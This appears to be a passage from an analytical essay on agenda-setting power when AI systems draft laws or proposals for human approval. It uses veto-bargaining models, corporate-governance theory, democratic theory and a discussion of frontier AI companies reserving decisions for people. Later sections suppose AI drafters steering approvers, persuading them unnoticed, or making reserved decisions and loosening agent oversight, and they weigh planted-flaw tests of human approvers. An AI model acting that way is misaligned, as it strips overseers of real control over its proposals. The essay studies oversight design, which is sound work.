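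The same thing can happen to a council. Suppose five councillors have ideals of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2. A proposal of +3.9 passes by three votes to two, with the councillors at −2 and −1 voting against it. The middle councillor decides the result, which is why *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) can treat a committee as its median member when the proposer learns only whether each proposal passes.

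How far the drafter can go depends on how bad the status quo is.

| Status quo | What the approver will accept | The drafter's best proposal |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | Anything from −4 to +4 | +3.9 |
| −2 | Anything from −2 to +2 | +2 |
| −1 | Anything from −1 to +1 | +1 |
| 0 | Only 0 | None |

Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. In Oregon, a school district could raise an amount without a vote that was based on its spending in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. Voters in a district that had spent little in 1916 therefore had more to lose by rejecting a generous budget.

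### Amendments and rival drafts

If the approver can amend the proposal, she changes +3.9 to 0, her ideal, and the drafter's advantage disappears. But amending takes effort. If she minds that effort as much as an outcome one unit from her ideal, she will accept anything between −1 and +1 and amend any other proposal. A drafter who knows this will propose +1. The right to amend can therefore influence a draft even if nobody uses it, so a unanimous vote without amendments is not enough to show that a council was powerless. For the right to have this effect, the approver has to know what she would prefer and be able to write it down.

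A rival drafter can also help. If the rival's ideal is −3 and the first drafter proposes +3.9, the rival wins by proposing −3. The first drafter can beat that with +2.9, the rival can answer with −2.8, and the proposals move towards 0.

This works because the two drafters want opposite things. If the rival's ideal were +3.5, it would propose +3.5, and the first drafter would have no reason to offer anything closer to 0, because it would like that even less. The approver would end up with +3.5. A council that asks two similar AI models for drafts may be in this position. If the drafters instead cared only about having their draft chosen, as two companies might if the council paid for the draft it adopted, each would try to propose something closer to 0 than the other, until both proposed 0.

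### How well the model fits AI drafts

Romer and Rosenthal assume that nobody else can make a proposal, but in Porto Alegre other councillors could have offered changes. The assumption is closer to true when an official has one draft and ten minutes to deal with it. She can ask a chatbot for another version in seconds, but only if she has some idea of what the first one is missing.

They also assume that the drafter knows what it wants and pushes for as much of it as possible. ChatGPT had no evident stake in water meters, and Rosário set the agenda. An AI system can still favour some options over others without a stake, and the analysts' experiment showed how strongly this can affect a decision. But a system that always proposed +3.9 would fail whenever the status quo was −2. To get +2, a drafter has to work out the most that will pass and propose that. A minister who uses the software could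 do this, and so could a company that sells it.

Such a drafter needs to know the approver's preferences, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that the drafter does. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that a drafter who is unsure of them may do best by offering a menu of options, from which the approver often gets exactly what she wants. The drafter's uncertainty thus protects her, and software that predicts how people will vote could remove that protection. For example, officials could use the Emirati system's information about public opinion to write laws that people want, or to find out how much people will tolerate.

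In the basic model, the approver also understands the draft and knows her own ideal. Lupia (1992) shows that under certain conditions, any uncertainty among voters leaves them with a choice between the status quo and the agenda-setter's favourite policy. The drafter may also influence what the approver thinks is best. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), the approver accepts proposals up to twice as far from the status quo as her expected ideal. With a status quo of −2 and an ideal of 0, her limit is +2. If an explanatory note convinces her that her ideal is +0.95, her limit rises by twice as much, to +3.9. ChatGPT wrote both the articles of the Porto Alegre ordinance and its rationale. The experiments with writing assistants suggest that people can change their opinions without noticing.

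Finally, the drafter in the model cannot change the status quo, but relying on AI to draft laws could change it, even if nobody intends it to. After years of this, a government may lose the staff who used to write its laws. Refusing a draft would then mean waiting a long time for another one, so the approver would be willing to accept worse drafts.

### When the approver cannot judge the draft

An approver who can't evaluate a draft can still ask why the drafter chose it. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, examine how far this should make her suspicious. In their example, each possible policy is worth *x* to the drafter and 2 − *x* to the approver, and *x* averages 1, so a policy picked at random is worth 1 to each of them. If the drafter instead picks its own favourite from *K* policies, the average value of *x* is

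1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*

With three policies this is 1.83, which leaves the approver with 0.17. With four it is 2.08, which leaves her slightly worse off than if nothing changed. An approver who cannot evaluate proposals at all should therefore accept a proposal when the drafter had up to three policies to choose from, and refuse it when the drafter had four or more. AI can produce dozens of workable drafts in an afternoon, so such suspicion could become more reasonable as drafting tools improve.

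A drafter behaves better when the approver might understand the draft, but this does not restore the approver's trust. Ali and colleagues work out a case with eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the approver can evaluate the proposal. The drafter proposes something good for both sides about 84 per cent of the time. An approver who cannot evaluate the proposal should still accept it only about 17 per cent of the time, and about two thirds of all proposals fail. Both sides would do better if someone drew a policy at random, because the approver could then safely accept it.

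People who approve AI drafts tend to make the opposite mistake and accept too much, as many of the doctors, analysts and developers in earlier experiments did. They may have seen the software as neutral and had no reason to wonder why it chose a particular draft, or refusing may have meant more work. The software may indeed have had no interests opposed to theirs, but a draft can be wrong even if it serves no one's interests. Ali and colleagues' approver knows that the drafter has its own interests and roughly how many options it had, whereas a council that receives an AI draft usually knows neither.

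A possible remedy is to ask the software for several versions. Ali and colleagues find that a menu can benefit both sides if it is broad compared with the drafter's full set of options, but that a narrow menu can make approval less likely than a single proposal would. Three versions chosen from a hundred possible ones, for example, may all suit the drafter.

### Ratification as a form of control

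Many organisations deliberately have different people write and approve proposals. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen explain why in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983). They divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, ratifying it, carrying it out and monitoring the results. Managers propose and carry out decisions, which Fama and Jensen call decision management, while the board of directors ratifies and monitors them, which they call decision control.

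The separation protects shareholders, who bear the losses if a decision goes wrong. Managers know the business in detail, so they are the best people to draft proposals, but they might spend the shareholders' money on themselves. If the same people proposed a project, approved it and judged its success, nobody could stop them. On this view, a board that leaves drafting to others keeps control of the company, and may control it better than a board that wrote its own plans and became attached to them.

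This is a good defence of approval, and it applies whether or not the drafter is human. But it requires the right people to carry out all four steps, and the Emirati plan assigns those steps differently from the way an ordinary company does.

| Step | Ordinary company | The Emirati plan |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Managers | Software |
| Ratifying | Board | Specialists review the draft before the government decides |
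| Carrying out | Managers | Officials, increasingly with AI agents |
| Monitoring | Board | Software follows enforcement and assesses effects |

If one system both drafts a law and measures its success, the people who ratify the next draft will rely on that system's assessment of how the last one worked. An independent audit office with its own data could restore the separation between drafting and evaluation. Officials could also use unrelated AI systems for the two tasks, although similar training might give both systems the same faults.

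A board's control also depends on its power to dismiss managers and set their pay, which gives managers a reason to bring it good proposals. A government can cancel a software contract, which may matter to the supplier, but this threat is weaker if the government has built its whole legislative process around one system.

Ratifying can also become a formality. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish the right to decide from effective control over the decision. When a subordinate knows much more than an overloaded superior, the superior keeps the right but usually approves what the subordinate recommends, which may be wise if their interests are close. Fama and Jensen also addressed a narrower question than self-governance, since a board can keep its managers honest without ever deciding what the company is for.

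### Authors and editors

In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a people should control its government both as an author and as an editor. Citizens act as authors, though indirectly, when they elect the politicians who make policy, and as editors when they challenge particular decisions before courts, tribunals or ombudsmen. An editor can demand a fair hearing and have a decision changed if the challenge succeeds. Pettit doesn't give each citizen a veto, since almost no policy would then survive.

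Pettit thinks a democracy needs both roles because they correct different failures. Elections encourage politicians to look for policies that serve people's common interests, and challenges help remove policies that do not. People who could only edit laws could get rid of bad ones but could not ensure that anyone proposed good ones. For example, if the drafting software never drafts a law to protect tenants' deposits, nobody votes against such a law and there is no decision to challenge, so tenants go on losing their deposits.

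In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI system called Landru that gathers everyone's wishes and designs policies that most people consider better than their politicians'. The politicians begin to adopt whatever it proposes, and the citizens eventually vote to let it make all policy. Slater accepts for the sake of argument that Landru's policies are excellent and reflect what people want, but he still thinks the people have lost some of their autonomy because they no longer authorise the decisions that shape their lives. He compares them to an employer whose assistant makes every important decision just as the employer would have made it.

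Slater thinks a vote to ratify the proposals could solve the problem. The votes would have to be regular, because autonomy belongs to a life or a history more than to a single decision. Voters would also need to know why the system chose a policy over the alternatives, though some people could explain this to the rest. Slater mentions Ireland, where a citizens' assembly helped set the question for the referendum on abortion. The voters did not write the proposal and could only accept or reject it, but it would be strange to say Ireland did not govern itself when it voted.

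Slater is right that a people can govern itself by approving what others wrote, but his conditions leave out agenda-setting power. Voters in the example above could understand +3.9, know the reasons for it, vote on it every year and accept it every time, and still be authorising a policy that almost any rival proposal would have beaten. Irish voters were in a stronger position because they could elect politicians who promised a different referendum, and because campaigners had argued about the question for decades before the assembly met.

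Citizens or directors who review AI drafts govern themselves only if they can do more than approve or reject them. They must be able to change a draft, ask for one on a subject the drafter has ignored, and turn to another drafter. They needn't do these things often, since a credible threat to do them will influence what the drafter proposes. A board could leave all the writing to AI and still govern itself if it discussed the company's purpose once a year, commissioned proposals to serve that purpose and sent some back. But even if every director is content, a board that only waits for proposals and approves the acceptable ones is letting the drafter decide the company's direction.

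In the Emirates, officials rather than the public would edit the AI's drafts. The Cabinet prepares federal laws and the rulers of the seven emirates ratify them, while the partly elected Federal National Council can suggest changes but cannot block a law. The new system would take account of public opinion, as Landru does. That might well produce laws that people like better, but it wouldn't give them the power to refuse one.

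### Decisions that AI companies reserve for people

AI companies face a similar question as their own AI agents take over more of the research that produces new models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses who authorises decisions with severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as starting an expensive training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of AI agents. According to public sources, people still make these decisions, usually chief executives, chief scientists or safety committees.

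It is much less clear which decisions people will keep. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic is considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" but has not said which. A public list of AI research tasks includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of computing power, but omits relaxing the monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how they make sure those people form their own judgment, and any reserved decision that an agent made anyway.

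A list of reserved decisions would show who has formal authority, but not who shaped the options. Suppose a safety committee reserves the decision to release a model, but an agent has already chosen the tests, summarised the results and proposed a date. The committee would be in much the same position as the manager with the leave request. Companies could also reserve some of those earlier choices, such as which safety tests a model must pass.

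### Planted flaws as a test of approvers

Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring whether people form their own judgment by planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit and counting how many the approvers override. Other fields already use similar tests. American airport security shows images of fictitious weapons on screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results only the testers know. Anthropic's study with planted dangerous commands was the same kind of test.

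A high score would be good evidence of competence, because it would show that the approvers could recognise a bad proposal, had enough time to do so and felt able to refuse it. A low score would be harder to interpret. An executive might have missed a flaw through ignorance or haste, or seen it and kept quiet because a delay would be unwelcome. The company could find out which by asking her about the proposal soon afterwards.

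Companies would have to count the sound proposals that approvers reject as well as the share of flaws they override, since an executive who refused everything would score 100 per cent on the second measure. Some of the most important decisions are also too rare to give a precise estimate. If a board received five planted proposals in a year and stopped four, its true rate of success could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate how well people do in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

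With a group, the score also depends on the voting rule. Suppose each of five committee members has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others, and votes on what she has noticed. If one objection is enough to stop a proposal, the committee stops

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or 83 per cent of the flawed proposals. If rejection takes a majority, it stops only 16 per cent. And if all five members rely on the same AI summary and notice or miss the same flaws, it stops 30 per cent under either rule. The same people can therefore appear vigilant or careless depending on how the committee works. This is useful to know, because a company can change a voting rule more easily than it can change its executives.

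The test is least informative about agenda-setting power. A planted flaw has to be clearly wrong, or the company could not score the answer. In the numerical example, that means a proposal above +4 or below −4, which would leave the approver worse off than the status quo. A perfect approver would reject all of those and score 100 per cent, but she would still accept +3.9, so the drafter would get its way every time.

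Executives who had gradually adopted an agent's view of acceptable risk could also score well on the test, because they might still catch every error in a safety calculation. They would probably miss only proposals they would once have considered too risky, and the test would include those only if its writers had kept the older standard.

A company could test for this kind of influence by repeating the analysts' experiment with its own senior staff and one of its past decisions. If most of them followed the agent's recommendation whichever way it went, the agent would be making decisions the company had reserved for people, even if the same staff had caught every planted flaw. The exercise would take a lot of senior staff time, so a company would probably use it only for recurring decisions, such as how much testing a model needs before release.
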